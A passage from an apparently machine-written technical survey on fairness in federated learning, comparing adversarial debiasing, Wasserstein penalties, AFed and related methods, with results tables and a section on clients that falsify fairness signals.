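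As a result, AFed's predictor becomes fairer while its representation reveals more about sex. This makes AFed a poor choice if other people will reuse the encoder.

AFed has two versions. In AFed-G, the server trains the generator to produce representations that every client's attribute head classifies correctly. In AFed-GAN, clients train the generator against a discriminator that tries to distinguish real representations from artificial ones, and the server averages the clients' copies of each network. This adversary judges whether a representation is real rather than which group it comes from.

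The experiments used five clients and five runs on Adult and three sets of face photographs, and the results appear only as graphs. On the photographs, AFed-GAN was much more accurate than FairFed or a fair model trained on pooled data, at a similar demographic parity gap. The advantage over the pooled model is surprising, because that model had access to all the data. The artificial examples may improve accuracy as well as fairness, or the pooled model may have needed more tuning. AFed-G matched AFed-GAN on Adult but did worse on the photographs, and its demographic parity gap varied more between runs. When only a fifth of the clients took part in each round, AFed-G barely improved on the baselines.

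AFed leaves combining privacy with fairness to future work, and the gap in protection is large. Clients upload the attribute head, and its bias term reveals the client's group mix just as an adversary's bias term does. AFed-G also needs each client's head separately, so secure aggregation would prevent the server from training the generator. On a phone with one user, the attribute head would learn to give the same answer for everyone, so heads from different phones would give the generator conflicting training signals.

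### Matching distributions by distance

The Wasserstein distance, like an adversary, measures how different two groups' representations are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every man's representation is 0.6 and every woman's is 0.2, the distance is 0.4. The best adversary separates the groups perfectly whether they are 0.4 or 0.04 apart, so its error stays at zero as they get closer, while the Wasserstein distance falls.

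Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, use this distance to measure the dependence between two quantities, comparing their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. They prove that, for a model's decisions and a sensitive attribute, this measure is proportional to a weighted sum of demographic parity gaps. In the loan example, the model approves 49% of all applicants, 62% of men and 36% of women, so each group differs from the average by 13 percentage points in approvals and 13 in refusals. With the simplest choice of distance, the measure is 0.26, equal to the demographic parity gap.

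Yes-or-no decisions provide no gradient, so Leteno and colleagues apply the measure to representations. They first train a second network to predict the attribute. The main model then learns a representation that is independent of the second network's.

This method still involves a minimax problem. To estimate the distance, Leteno and colleagues train a critic, a network optimized to find the largest difference between the two distributions, with a limit on how steeply its output can change. In a federation, clients that each have data from only one group would have to share the critic, so it would drift as FADE's adversary does, and its updates could leak information in a similar way.

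A simpler penalty could match only the groups' average representations, which clients can calculate with secure sums and no critic. But groups with matching averages can still differ greatly, as in the earlier example where women's representations were all 0 and men's were +1 or −1.

Leteno and colleagues trained the second network on 8,640 synthetic sentences from an unrelated dataset. It still predicted gender with 98.1% accuracy, and the fairness of the final model barely changed. A client without attribute labels could therefore use such a network, although the client would then be inferring its customers' sex.

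### Head-to-head results

Few federated studies compare adversarial training with other fairness methods. The main experiments on FairFed, FedMinMax, FedFACT and AFed have no adversarial baseline. Those on LG-FedAvg and FADE compare fairness mainly with models that have no adversary. One reason is that few of the works Salazar and colleagues reviewed use an adversary. Wasif and colleagues compared RESFL with FairFed, but RESFL's adversary may contribute little to its fairness gain.

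Better test data now exists for medical images. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates six federated methods on eye scans from 16,681 patients, divided into three simulated sites, and on two chest X-ray collections, each treated as a separate client. It also introduces FairLoRA, which shares most of a small model update between groups but gives each group its own scaling values.

The clearest comparison with an adversary comes from centralised training. Leteno and colleagues compared methods for predicting people's occupations from short biographies, with gender as the sensitive attribute. All methods started from the same fixed text encoder. The fairness score is 100 minus the typical difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe that predicts gender from the representation. Each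 figure is an average over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Fairness score | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 85.5 ± 0.1 | 86.1 ± 0.4 | 97.9 ± 0.4 |
| Adversary | 84.8 ± 0.7 | 90.3 ± 0.4 | 89.1 ± 8.0 |
| Adversary with balanced training data | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 91.4 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 6.1 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 85.2 ± 0.0 | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.4 |
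| GATE with balanced training data | 84.4 ± 0.1 | 92.7 ± 0.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

The adversary and the Wasserstein penalty were about equally fair. The adversary hid gender better, but a probe still recovered it most of the time, and results varied heavily with the random seed. The Wasserstein penalty was more stable and slightly more accurate, but barely hid gender. GATE, which relies on balanced training data, was the fairest method, although its representation revealed gender almost perfectly. Hiding the attribute is therefore unnecessary if the goal is equal opportunity on one known task.

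Hiding the sensitive attribute more thoroughly did not help either. With a different encoder, raising the weight of the Wasserstein penalty from 1 to 100 lowered the probe's accuracy from 96.7% to 77.7%, but the fairness score also fell, from 89.0 to 87.9, and balanced accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%. This fits the theory, since invariance guarantees demographic parity but the score measures a different criterion.

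The Wasserstein penalty had a larger advantage in a test on tweets with dialect as the attribute, where its fairness score was 91.4 ± 0.3, compared with 81.5 ± 2.0 for the adversary. But Leteno and colleagues took the adversary's figures from earlier papers. When those earlier experiments also trained the text encoder, the adversary's fairness score was 90.4 ± 1.1, and the probe's accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 86.9% for the penalty. An adversary seems to work well only when the encoder is trained too, which matters for federations that start from a large pretrained model and train only a few layers on top.

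Stability is hard to compare across the federated studies. Ezzeldin and colleagues average over 20 seeds and FedFACT averages over five, but neither gives standard deviations in its main tables.

### Clients that report false fairness signals

All these methods depend on clients to train and report honestly. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single malicious client raised the demographic parity gap on Adult from 0.368 to 0.442 under FairFed, about as much as under plain FedAvg. Accuracy did not fall, so a server that checked only accuracy would have missed the attack. FairTrade, a method that searches for the best balance between fairness and accuracy, limited the gap to 0.049. *Fairis* proves that FairFed's weighting rule allows a biased client to keep its influence. It replaces that rule with one that gives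 a client less weight as its reported gap grows, but still assumes that clients report their gaps honestly. Without attackers, no aggregation rule was best on all three financial datasets tested. A shared adversary is also vulnerable, because a client can train it on false attribute labels, and secure aggregation makes such a client harder to find.

### When to use an adversary

The choice depends mostly on what the developer needs to make fair, and on what clients know and can disclose.

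| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other people will reuse the representation for tasks nobody has chosen yet | Adversary on the representation, tested with strong probes | The other federated methods above correct one predictor, and AFed makes the representation more revealing |
| Inputs are images, text or sensor readings, with many small cues to the attribute | Adversary, if clients can train the encoder | Nobody can list the cues and remove them by hand |
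| One known decision, and the client knows the person's group when deciding | Thresholds set after training | Lowest cost, with the best results in FedFACT's tests |
| One known decision, but the group is unknown when deciding | Constraint on the gap during training | The finished model doesn't need the attribute |
| Clients hold several groups, in very different proportions | Local debiasing with FairFed | The server learns only totals |
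| Each client holds one group, and the goal is to help the group with the highest error | FedMinMax with secure sums | It needs no attribute classifier, and no client needs data on a second group |
| Groups use different clients, so every local gap is zero | Global constraint or thresholds; a shared adversary if the representation must be reusable | FairFed's weights and local adversaries do not respond to this gap |
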